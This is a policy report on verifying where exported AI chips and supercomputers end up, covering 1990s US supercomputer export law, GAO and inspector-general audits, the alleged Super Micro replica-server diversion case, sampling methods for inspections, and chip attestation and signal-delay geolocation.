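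The Commerce Department's instructions for supercomputer visits in the 1990s would suit AI data centres fairly well. Inspectors had to record the machine's serial number, check whether anyone had upgraded it, find out where it had gone if the owner had resold it, and ask who could use it remotely and for what purpose. They also had to judge whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site, which might suggest military work. Strict security would be of little use as a clue at AI clusters, because ordinary commercial ones have it too.

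After the visit, a specialist proposes one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is using the goods as the licence and the regulations allow. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, such as goods in the wrong place. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access or could not be found. A favourable rating closes the case. After an unfavourable or unverified rating, the specialist should put the company on an internal watch list, which licensing officers consult when the company next appears in an application. An unfavourable rating should also start an investigation. BIS also keeps a public Unverified List to warn exporters about customers it has been unable to check.

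BIS cannot punish anyone based on a site visit alone. It has to gather more evidence and then either bring its own administrative case or persuade the Justice Department to prosecute.

### The supercomputer law of 1997

The closest precedent for verifying AI chips began in 1996, when the United States relaxed its export rules for computers. Officials rated computers in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a measure of peak performance like TPP. Under the new rules, an exporter could sell a computer of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian customer in a "tier 3" country without a licence, and the exporter decided whether the customer was civilian. Tier 3 consisted of 50 countries that the US government considered military or proliferation concerns, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel.

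*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes two cases in which computers reached military users. In the first, Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers, after the United States had refused several exports for nuclear-related purposes. Russia installed them at Arzamas-16, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. The United States demanded them back, but after two years of negotiations Russia agreed only to move them to a new commercial computing centre, which opened in the same town in October 1999. In the second case, a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a licence to a military research institute in Changsha, China. A US government review reportedly found it there, and the computer was returned to the United States in November 1997.

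Congress passed its new law that same month. The law, as given in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, required exporters to notify Commerce before sending a tier 3 country any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. If any of five agencies objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to verify every such computer after shipment, report the results to Congress each year and explain any check it had not made. Commerce Under Secretary Bill Reinsch had objected to the new requirements at a hearing a few days earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

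The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Report* (1999) noted that exports of these computers were growing faster than expected. US companies sold 390 of them to tier 3 countries in the law's first year. GAO found that Commerce had completed checks on 104:

| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
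| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Others | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Commerce told Congress that all 104 checks were favourable. That total left out a check in which officials had found that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user, apparently in violation of the export rules. Because the investigation was still open, Commerce counted those two among the computers it had not yet verified. A regulator that leaves open investigations out of its results will overstate its pass rate, since suspicious cases take longest to close.

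GAO's report gives no dollar cost for the programme. Commerce complained that the visits took staff away from investigations, but could not name any other check it had skipped as a result. Travelling teams made about 40 checks on each trip to India and Hong Kong in 2003. If two agents spent two to three weeks on such a trip, a rough estimate is that each check took less than one working day of one agent's time, excluding preparation and flights.

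Commerce also predicted that it would soon be impossible to visit every computer, because computers were becoming faster and cheaper. GAO pointed out that Commerce had no analysis showing when this would happen.

### Why the duty shrank

Commerce was right about the trend. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. If the 2,000 MTOPS threshold had stayed in place, the department would have had to send officials to inspect office PCs.

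The Clinton administration raised the notification threshold to 6,500 MTOPS, a change it announced in July 1999. The original law still required physical checks from 2,000 MTOPS upwards, so Congress amended it that October to make the verification threshold rise with the notification threshold. Further increases followed, to 12,500 and then 28,000. According to the text of the 2001 rule on vLex, the threshold rose to 85,000 on 20 March 2001. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* confirms that exporters no longer had to send notifications for tier 3 countries from that date. This was probably because any machine fast enough to require one now needed a licence anyway.

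The licence threshold rose again in March 2002, to 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the law's original threshold. The new figure matched the performance of a popular server with 32 Intel Itanium processors. Manufacturers argued that foreign competitors would sell comparable machines if American firms could not, and buyers could link several slower computers together to get round a limit on any single machine. President Clinton had supported ending the controls in January 2001, saying that no meaningful standard for them was left.

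GAO disputed this reasoning in May 2000. In testimony posted on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, it complained that the administration had relaxed controls based on what manufacturers expected to mass-produce, not what they had sold. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 provisions. The duty to verify remained law, but it applied to fewer and fewer kinds of machine.

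A fixed TPP threshold for inspecting every chip would probably be overtaken in the same way. AI chips are easier to inspect, though, because the largest AI firms install them by the thousand in the same buildings, whereas the computers that overtook the old threshold were spread across office desks. A regulator could therefore require visits to large sites instead of individual machines, and the number of sites is likely to grow much more slowly than the number of chips.

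### What GAO found in 2004

GAO's later study covered far more than computers. Commerce approved 26,340 dual-use licences in fiscal years 2000 to 2002, of which 7,680 were for 14 "countries of concern", including China, India and Russia. GAO read the reports on all 428 post-shipment checks officials completed in those countries, equivalent to about 6 per cent of the licences approved for them. It also surveyed the agents who made the visits and spoke to 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia.

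Officials had rated 82 per cent of the checks favourable, but in 62 of these cases, more than one in six, no agent had inspected or even seen the item. One Russian company had imported thermal cameras for demonstrations, and all but one were out in the field when the agents arrived. The agents took the company's word for the rest and rated the check favourable. About a quarter of all the checks took place at the offices of an importer that might have resold the goods, rather than at the end user's.

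The visits were also a poor check on compliance with licence conditions. Nearly every licence had conditions, such as a ban on military use or on connecting a computer to a wide-area network. Nine of the 25 companies told GAO that officials had neither asked about these conditions nor tried to verify compliance. Only five had a copy of them. Several Indian companies thought "conditions" meant the terms of the sale, and one produced its sales contract when GAO asked to see the licence conditions.

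A lack of training explained some of this. More than three-quarters of the agents who answered the survey had received none in electronics, telecommunications or several other fields that together accounted for 89 per cent of the checks. But about two-thirds thought it easy to assess compliance for digital computers, which suggests that accelerators may also be easy to check. Before checking chipmaking tools in China in 2003, Commerce gave a team of engineers a day's training on the equipment. The team concluded that the company had complied.

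Even a well-trained visitor learns little about a computer's use by looking at it. GAO warned in testimony in May 2000 that the checks, "as traditionally conducted", confirmed where a computer was but not how it was used. Similarly, an inspector can count the accelerators in a data hall without learning whose model they are training.

The third weakness was that unfavourable checks had limited consequences. Commerce put 53 companies on its watch list after 81 unfavourable checks worldwide, but those companies could still obtain licences. Officials told GAO that no closed enforcement case had started with a post-shipment check, but they could not have been certain because their database did not record how cases began.

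Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendations but thought GAO expected too much of the visits. It said a check is valid "at one point in time" and cannot guarantee that a buyer will behave properly afterwards. That is a fair defence of the inspectors, but it limits how much a regulator of AI firms can conclude from one visit, because a firm can move its servers the next day. GAO replied that the department's own guidance had called the checks its first line of defence. Commerce conceded that the examples of favourable ratings GAO had criticised should have been graded differently, and said that new rules required teams to carry the licence conditions with them.

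### Visits in China

China's restrictions on visits explain most of the failures under the supercomputer law. Until June 1998, China allowed no post-shipment visits, citing its sovereignty. That month, its trade ministry and the Commerce Department reached a legally nonbinding arrangement on visits that did not cover earlier shipments. In practice, Commerce could visit only computers that had come with an end-user certificate from the Chinese government.

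Those two limits ruled out checks on 187 of the 190 unchecked machines in China. Of the 187, 105 had arrived before the arrangement. The other 82 arrived later but had no certificate, because Commerce required exporters to obtain one only for shipments after 11 February 1999, about eight months after the arrangement. Commerce was therefore partly to blame for the missing certificates.

By January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700 inspections, according to testimony by Michael Garcia, then Commerce's head of export enforcement. Some were for computers no longer advanced enough to need controls, but he also testified that the Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced machines with potential military uses. The following year a Chinese official told GAO that a new arrangement, still under negotiation, would open more kinds of goods to inspection. A September 2008 GAO audit, listed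 in GlobalSecurity's *Government Accountability Office*, concerned chipmaking equipment in China under the validated end-user programme, which let approved buyers receive certain goods without individual licences. According to the audit's title, difficulties with the programme might keep Commerce from ensuring that buyers used the equipment as intended.

Under an October 2022 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put a company on the Unverified List if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, and can begin moving it to the Entity List after another 60 days. The number of exports to China and Hong Kong that BIS selected for post-shipment checks rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in 2023, then fell to 174 in 2024. The threat of listing probably contributed to the increase, but China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions during this period. In its November 2026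 rule on advanced chips, BIS extended the threat of penalties to governments, warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and stricter licence requirements.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 642 checks that BIS had selected, covering China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and found that 99 were still open in BIS's tracking system. In 23 cases nobody had made the visit. In most of the other 76, the visit had taken place but specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor within the five or ten days that BIS guidance allows. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year.

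The 23 shipments that nobody visited were worth only about $1.75 million, so the late paperwork may have mattered more. Specialists had failed to open required investigations in five cases, and in 13 they had left companies with bad results off the watch list. A licensing officer who looked up one of those companies would have seen no warning. BIS's managers learned of the problem from the auditors. BIS's software could not send reminders about overdue checks, so supervisors had to review cases one at a time. An earlier audit, published in May 2026, had found similar lapses in follow-up for Russia and Belarus.

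The inspector general calculated that BIS selected fewer than one in 10,000 exports to China and Hong Kong for checks over the five years. This ratio is a poor measure of how well BIS covers sensitive goods, because the total of 9.3 million includes every kind of export, and most goods need no licence.

### What the checks have caught

The visits have produced some results. One found the two computers that the distributor had sold to a military user. In another case from the early 2000s, officials discovered that a company was diverting crime-control equipment to China, and Commerce refused a licence application involving it. The 2003 trips to India and Hong Kong led to several investigations and several candidates for the Unverified List. After a GAO audit of missile and drone technology, BIS selected related goods for visits, and GAO reported largely favourable results.

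It is hard to say how much these visits contribute to the wider enforcement success of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). For fiscal 2025, BIS reported 705 detentions of goods, 232 seizures and 65 criminal convictions, but did not say how many began with an end-use check. It is also impossible to count the buyers who followed the rules because they expected a visit.

Under the supercomputer law, reviews before shipment stopped more sales than visits after shipment did. Between February 1998 and March 1999, exporters gave notice of 938 proposed sales, and agencies objected to 101. Commerce later licensed 16 of those, refused six, and returned the other 79 applications without a decision, which in effect blocked the exports. Some customers had cancelled or changed their orders, and Commerce did not track exporters who applied again, so the exact number of sales the law prevented is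 unknown but below 85. Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had previously received such computers without a licence.

A regulator of AI firms could copy this by asking for notice before a large delivery of chips or a move between sites. It would then know about the chips before any could go missing.

### Staff, money and the share of chips within reach

In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 54 before licensing and 1,786 after shipment. It processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so there were roughly six post-shipment checks for every 100 applications. The share of licences it checked was probably lower, because BIS also visits buyers of goods that needed no licence.

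Few people do this work. BIS had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025 and hoped to have 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). In *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the head of BIS said it had 25 enforcement officials abroad and asked Congress for enough money to station 65. If about 12 officers made 88 per cent of the checks in 2025, each averaged about 135 that year. At that pace, an officer has at most two days for each visit, including travel and paperwork.

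The money has grown quickly from a low base:

| Fiscal year | Budget for BIS's enforcement unit |
|---|---|
| 2025 | $87 million |
| 2026 | $122 million |
| 2027 (request) | $301 million |

The figure for 2025 comes from Peters's *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), and the other two come from Kessler. The 2026 budget paid for 299 positions and was smaller than the $170 million price of the failed server order from the supposed Thai buyer. Peters, who runs the enforcement unit, described its resources as "spread thin", and Kessler thought the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

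Congress may not approve the full increase. For 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested $303 million for the whole agency in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). It received $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. More money would not fix everything. BIS's funding had already grown by $97 million between 2013 and 2024, and in June 2025 GAO still had to recommend that Commerce carry out long-term workforce planning.

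BIS does not publish how many of its visits concern accelerators, so nobody outside the government can calculate what share of chip shipments it checks. That share would be hard to interpret, since one shipment may contain eight chips and the next 8,000. The number of sites that officers could inspect is more informative. If a serious count at a large data centre takes two officers a week, all 25 officials abroad could inspect about 560 sites a year by working on nothing else for 45 weeks. If they spent a fifth of that time on AI chips, they could inspect about 110, enough to cover many of the largest foreign clusters but not the small trading companies and rented halls through which smugglers prefer to work.

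### When the firm is on home ground

Inspectors in the United States do not need a foreign ministry's permission, and they can return the following week. If a firm has to expect another visit at any time, it matters less that, as Commerce told GAO, a check is valid only on the day it is made. A domestic regulator can also send a specialist in data-centre hardware, since it does not need one officer to cover chemicals, machine tools and lasers across a whole region.

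BIS's special agents may not conduct investigations during a check abroad, but in the United States they can make arrests, execute warrants, issue administrative subpoenas and seize goods about to leave the country illegally. These powers exist to enforce export law, so a regulator looking for undeclared chips within the country would need separate authority to enter buildings and demand records.

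It would also need its own staff. Most of BIS's domestic field offices have about 10 to 12 agents who cover several states, according to a former senior agent cited in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025). Kessler told Congress that enforcement officials already had more cases and leads than they could handle.

Domestic inspectors would also lack the export paperwork that their colleagues abroad can bring. Unless suppliers have to report their deliveries, an inspector at a site in Texas will have only the firm's own declaration.

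## What an inspector must test

An inspector with access to the right building and an accurate delivery list can still get a false result. In August 2025, auditors from Super Micro, a Californian server maker, recorded 2,107 servers at a customer's warehouses in South-East Asia. US prosecutors allege that the auditors saw non-working replicas and that the real machines had already gone to China.

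### The Super Micro case

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, three men used a South-East Asian company as a front for Chinese buyers. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and director of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang ran its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The front company allegedly ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming they were for its own use. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in April and May 2025. New export restrictions were due on 13 May, and Liaw had allegedly texted the buyer, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion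 in Nvidia chips and servers to China*).

Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts, and as the orders grew they put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases, and arranged for a "friendly" Super Micro auditor to carry out an inspection in late 2024.

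The audit of August 2025 was meant to be stricter. According to Gerut's account of the indictment, Sun planned to use about 100 workers, forklift operators and a shuttle bus to prepare the warehouses. He later texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw placed new orders within days. It is unclear how many of the 2,107 units were replicas. Gerut mentions hundreds, while the U.S. Department of Justice refers to thousands over the whole scheme.

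In December 2025, a BIS officer came to conduct a post-shipment verification. The day before, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas by moving labels and serial-number stickers, and surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun then answered the officer's questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors called this an attempt to pass the inspection but did not say whether it succeeded, so the case is better evidence about the company's audit than about the government's inspection.

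Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026) and is due back in court in May 2027. Chang was still at large in October (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which said in August that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

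On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the scheme partly served Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that Nvidia had stopped supplying. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reported that Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who the orders were for.

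Sun's plea supports the outline of this story, though Liaw may still contest many of the details. If the allegations are true, the scheme got past document reviews, interviews and a physical count. It would probably have failed if somebody had plugged in a few servers picked at random.

### Three questions with different tests

An inspector needs to know whether a machine is the one on the list, whether it works and whether it will stay where it is. Confirming one of these gives little evidence about the other two. A replica can carry a genuine label, a working server can be on loan from another site, and the correct server can be moved the next morning. The table shows which tests detect each problem, with rough times for trained staff testing a server with eight accelerators.

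| Test | Time per server | Non-working replica | Working server on loan | Listed server that leaves next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the boxes | Seconds | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Read the outside label | Under a minute | Misses if it has a genuine label | Misses if someone moved the label | Misses |
| Open the case and read the serial numbers inside | 30–60 minutes | Catches | Usually catches | Misses |
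| Start the server and query its chips | 10–20 minutes | Catches | Catches if the reply is honest | Misses |
| Run a timed calculation | A few minutes more | Catches | Misses, unless the chips are a different model | Misses |
| Attach a seal and come back | Minutes, plus a second visit | Misses | Misses, unless its owner takes it back | Catches |

### Is this the machine on the list?

Inspectors usually start with labels because they are quick to read. At 30 seconds each, one person can read 2,107 labels in about 18 hours. But a label identifies only the object it is attached to, and the people with the most reason to move a label often have sole access to the machine for months.

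The serial numbers on a server's circuit boards are harder to fake than those on its case, and an inspector can compare them with the server maker's build record. Reading them takes much longer, because somebody has to shut the server down, slide it out of the rack, open it and perhaps remove parts that cover the markings. Nvidia's own eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so moving it takes a lift or several people. For servers still in their boxes, weighing is a quick first check because an empty case weighs far less than a full one, though anyone making replicas could add ballast.

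Software can do the same job faster. Each accelerator stores its serial number electronically and reports it on request. Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lists the installed parts and runs whenever the server has power, even if the main machine is off. An inspector could collect the serial numbers for a whole hall this way in an afternoon. But the firm controls the software that relays them and could alter it to report any number it liked. Attestation, in which the chip cryptographically signs its response, is meant to prevent this.

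Until inspectors can rely on signed answers, the best approach is probably to query every machine electronically and open a few, chosen at random, to check whether the numbers on the boards match the answers. A firm that had altered the software would then risk being caught each time an inspector opened a machine.

### Does it work?

An inspector can expose an empty case by starting the server, but this does not prove that the accelerators inside are the declared model or that all eight work. To test that, the inspector can have the chips run a calculation whose speed and answer are easy to check.

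An inspector can test whether a chip matches its label by timing how long it takes to multiply two square tables of numbers, a task AI chips are built for. If each table has n rows and n columns, the multiplication takes about 2n³ operations. With n = 16,384, that is about 8.8 trillion. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak needs about 9 milliseconds. The older A100 has a peak of 312 trillion operations a second, so it needs at least 28 milliseconds. If the inspector repeats the task thousands of times with fresh numbers, the difference is large enough to measure with an ordinary watch, and an A100 labelled as an H100 will fail the test.

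The inspector can check the answers on a laptop without repeating the full multiplication. Suppose the server returns C as the product of A and B. The inspector picks a random column of numbers, r, multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result. The final column should equal C × r, apart from small rounding errors, and will almost certainly differ if C is wrong. This check, known as Freivalds' algorithm, needs about 6n² operations, or 1.6 billion, which takes a laptop a few seconds at most.

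A dishonest firm could connect a weak machine to a real cluster elsewhere and let the cluster do the calculation. The inspector can prevent this by unplugging the network cables and measuring the electricity the server uses. Eight H100s at full load draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, and it would be very difficult to produce both the right answers and the right power draw without the chips.

Hardware in storage is harder to test. A complete H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, more than an ordinary warehouse socket can supply, so the inspector would need a test bench with its own power supply. Nvidia's rack-sized systems with 72 Blackwell GPUs need liquid cooling and roughly 120 kilowatts, so testing one in a warehouse is not realistic. The inspector would have to open a few crates, read the serial numbers, seal the crates, and wait until the systems are installed to test whether they work.

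Genuine servers sometimes fail to start. If 2 per cent of them fail on any given day, a sample of 59 has about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one failure. The inspector should therefore open any server that does not start, because a broken accelerator is easy to tell from an empty slot.

### Does it stay here?

A firm with three sites could show the same machines three times, moving them overnight between visits. The simplest defence is to record the chips' serial numbers at each site and look for duplicates. Inspectors could also visit all the sites on the same day, but this takes more people.

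To find out whether a firm removes machines after an inspection, inspectors must either return or leave monitoring equipment behind. Nuclear inspectors use cameras and tamper-evident seals, which show whether somebody has opened a container. Seals would work well on crates of stored accelerators. They would be a nuisance on running racks because technicians need to replace failed parts, and the firm would have to log each opening so that the inspector could compare the log with the parts removed. Cameras in a data hall raise confidentiality problems. Remote checks could eventually replace many of the return visits.

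Installed machines are easier to keep track of than boxed ones, because removing them interrupts jobs and reduces the site's electricity use. An inspector should be more suspicious of long storage, because accelerators lose value quickly as newer models appear. At the average price in the failed Thai order, 2,107 servers would have cost about $480 million. An owner may have a good reason to leave servers in boxes, such as a delayed substation, but should be able to say where they will go and when, so that the inspector can visit the building. At 10 kilowatts each, 2,107 servers need about 21 megawatts, not counting cooling. A landlord or an electricity company can confirm whether a hall has that much power, which is a better test of a lease than checking its signature.

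### How many machines to test

Testing every server for an hour would take one person more than a year for a stock the size of Super Micro's audit. Fortunately, a small random sample is usually enough. Let f be the share of the listed machines that are false, s the chance that the test detects a false machine, and n the number of machines in the sample. A machine picked at random then has a chance of s × f of being false and failing the test. The chance that this happens at least once in n picks is about:

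1 − (1 − s × f)^n

Suppose that 5 per cent of the 2,107 servers (about 105) are false, and that the test always detects a false one. The chance that a randomly chosen server is genuine is 0.95. The chance that 59 are all genuine is 0.95^59, or a little under 5 per cent, so an inspector who tests 59 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false server. The true chance is slightly higher, because the inspector does not pick the same machine twice. At an hour per server, four people could test all 59 in about two working days.

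The total number of machines hardly matters. A sample of 59 would work almost as well for 20,000 servers as for 2,107, provided that the same share were false. The quality of the test matters much more, as the sample sizes needed for a 95 per cent chance show:

| Share of machines that are false | Test detects all of them | Test detects half | Test detects one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 11 | 59 |
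| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | More than 2,107 |

If the inspector only reads labels, and the firm can move them, s is close to zero. The formula then gives a result close to zero for any n, so reading all 2,107 labels is no better than reading ten. Even if inspectors noticed something odd about one replica in a hundred, and 5 per cent of the machines were replicas, they would have only about a 65 per cent chance of finding one after checking the entire stock.

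In the alleged Super Micro scheme, checking whether a random sample of servers ran would have taken less work than reading all the labels, because the fraud was so large. If only 300 of the 2,107 servers were replicas, switching on 20 at random would have given a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If half were replicas, five would have been enough.

Small frauds are much harder to catch. With two false servers among 2,107, an inspector would need to test 1,636 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A regulator should therefore decide in advance how large a discrepancy it needs to detect. Two missing servers hold perhaps 16 accelerators. That might matter to an export agency investigating smuggling, but it would make no difference to an estimate of a large AI firm's computing power.

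The formula also depends on the inspector choosing the machines. If the inspector accepts the host's suggestion to check the pallets nearest the door, or skips the back row because the host says the forklift cannot reach it, the sample is no longer random. A firm could also keep all its false machines in one of three warehouses, and an inspector who visited only the other two would have no chance of finding them. The safest procedure is to number every machine on the full list, draw the sample after arriving, and insist on seeing exactly those machines.

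### Notice and independence

The people who prepared the warehouses in the Super Micro case evidently knew when the inspectors were coming. The August plan needed about 100 workers, and the December relabelling allegedly took place on the eve of the visit. An unannounced inspection would have left much less time for either.

Inspectors will find it hard to avoid giving some notice, because data centres have security checks and electrical hazards that make an escort necessary, and a foreign government may insist on advance warning. A regulator could tell a firm a week ahead that it will inspect one of five sites, name the site two hours before arriving and choose the machines only once its inspectors are inside. It could also forbid the firm to move hardware once the firm receives the first notice.

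How much notice inspectors can safely give also depends on the test. A firm may be able to relabel replicas already in the building within a day, but it cannot obtain hundreds of working H100 servers that quickly unless it can borrow them. Inspectors who can start the machines and check their serial numbers can therefore safely give more notice than inspectors who only count boxes.

The choice of inspector was an even bigger weakness in this case. Chang, who helped run the sales side, allegedly chose the "friendly" auditor in 2024 and worked with the buyer's executives to manage access during audits. During the August audit, a Super Micro compliance worker was allegedly off site, being entertained at the buyer's expense. Super Micro also had a financial interest in a favourable result, since the buyer ranked 11th among its customers in fiscal 2024 and brought in $99.7 million in revenue.

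Auditors need practical rules to stay independent. Whoever assigns them should have no responsibility for sales, the auditors should pay for their own hotels and meals, and two should go together so that one absence does not end the inspection. They should send their report to the regulator and the company at the same time. After the indictment, Super Micro's board moved toward this kind of independence by hiring a law firm and forensic accountants who would report "directly" to two of its directors, according to Fortune (2026). In a later Fortune (2026) article, an outside commentator described the alleged fake customer and its "Potemkin warehouse" as a serious compliance failure and called a truly independent inquiry essential.

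Government inspectors have no sales to protect, but they can still depend too much on their hosts. The BIS officer in December allegedly got answers from a man using a false name and job. Inspectors should check the identity of the people they interview and put technical questions to the technicians who run the machines.

### Objections from firms

AI firms have a serious objection to letting outsiders run software on their servers. A machine in use may hold model weights or a cloud customer's data, and a careless or corrupt inspector could copy them or leave malicious code behind. The inspector doesn't need any of that data, so the firm can first move its work off the chosen server, disconnect the server from the network and remove its disks. It can then start the machine from a read-only test program that its own engineers have examined, and afterwards wipe the server and reinstall its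 own software. The inspector has to stay with the machine throughout, or seal it, so that nobody can swap it while the firm is clearing it.

Giving a firm weeks to study the test program also gives the firm time to work out how to fool it. The inspector can reduce this risk by choosing the input numbers on the day of the inspection. A cautious firm might still refuse to run any outside program on its hardware, and the regulator would then have to resort to opening cases.

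Downtime is a weaker objection. If accelerators rent for $5 an hour each, taking 59 eight-chip servers out of use for an hour costs $2,360. Interrupting a large training run costs more, since thousands of chips may have to stop and restart from the last saved copy of the model. Stopping 10,000 chips for half an hour would cost $25,000, a small sum for a firm with hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Servers in large clusters also fail regularly, so operators usually have spare machines and a routine for swapping them in. The regulator could allow a few hours for the swap, provided that the firm did not choose which servers to release.

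### Machines that are not on the list

If all 59 machines in a random sample pass a reliable test, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the listed machines are false. A sample from the list cannot reveal undeclared chips. Super Micro's auditors could at least check the warehouses against their own company's sales figures, which the buyer did not control.

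## Checking a chip's location and identity remotely

Many recent accelerators can prove their identity over a network using a secret key stored inside the chip. The time a chip takes to answer a request also sets an upper limit on its distance from the sender. With both checks, a regulator could confirm daily some of what an inspector confirms on a visit, but only for chips that are switched on, connected and enrolled in the scheme.

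### How attestation works

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its own identity or state. It relies on a pair of linked numbers: a private key, which signs messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The process has four steps:

1. In the factory, the manufacturer stores a private key in the chip, where ordinary software cannot read it. The manufacturer also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
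2. Later, a verifier sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number that the verifier has never used before.
3. The chip reduces its firmware (the built-in software that runs it) to a short digital summary, attaches the challenge, and signs both with its private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, the challenge against the number it sent, and the firmware summary against the manufacturer's reference value.

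A firm cannot reuse an old answer because it would contain the wrong random number, and any change to a new answer would invalidate its signature. The firm's software could misreport a plain serial number, but it cannot forge a signed answer, only block one. An empty case with a genuine sticker would also fail the check because it has no key.

The verifier learns that a particular genuine chip was running approved firmware just after the challenge went out. It does not learn who owns the chip, whose model the chip is training or how many other chips are in the next hall. Determining the chip's location takes a separate measurement.

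### Location from signal delay

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, the figure that *AI Compute Governance* uses. A challenge and its answer cover the distance between server and chip twice, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × t km from the server that sent the challenge.

Suppose a firm declares a chip at a data centre near Batu Pahat, a town in southern Malaysia. A trusted server in Singapore gets an answer from the chip after 2 milliseconds, so the chip is within 200 km of it. A second server in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from the first, gets an answer after 2.5 milliseconds, so the chip is within 250 km of that server. The chip must be where the two circles overlap. The overlap is at least 60 km from the Singapore server, so the chip is not in Singapore. It is mostly southern Malaysia and sea, but includes some Indonesian islands.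 The answers are therefore consistent with the declaration but don't prove that the chip is in Malaysia. They do rule out China, because an answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

Extra delay can only make the circles larger. If the network is busy, or the firm deliberately delays the answer, the Singapore server might wait 30 milliseconds. The chip could then be anywhere within 3,000 km, which includes both Batu Pahat and Shenzhen. But a chip in Shenzhen can't answer Singapore in 2 milliseconds, because the signal would have to travel faster than light. Round-trip time is therefore what *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls "one-sided evidence", in that a fast answer proves that the chip is near but a slow one proves very little.

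Avellar warns that smugglers could use private fibre and high-speed links to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This would fool a verifier who estimates distance from typical internet delays, which are longer than the physical minimum, but not one who uses the minimum for fibre. The exception is radio and laser signals, which travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier facing a very well-equipped opponent should allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time instead of 100. The chip's computing time also adds to the measured delay. If it needs 10 milliseconds to compute a signature, the circle's radius grows by 1,000 km, so a good design has the chip do the slow calculations before the clock starts.

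### Trials and stolen keys

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that signal delay locates a chip much less precisely than GPS but is harder to fake. According to Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, a start-up has since programmed an H100 to exchange messages with Google data centres around the world and located it to within 500 km. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports more precise results. Using 167 servers at known locations, its tests placed a V100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2017, within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. The tests narrowed the position of a newer B200 to 44 km.

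That is easily accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not two buildings in the same town. The paper also describes its method as suited to cooperative hosts, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against an owner trying to defeat it.

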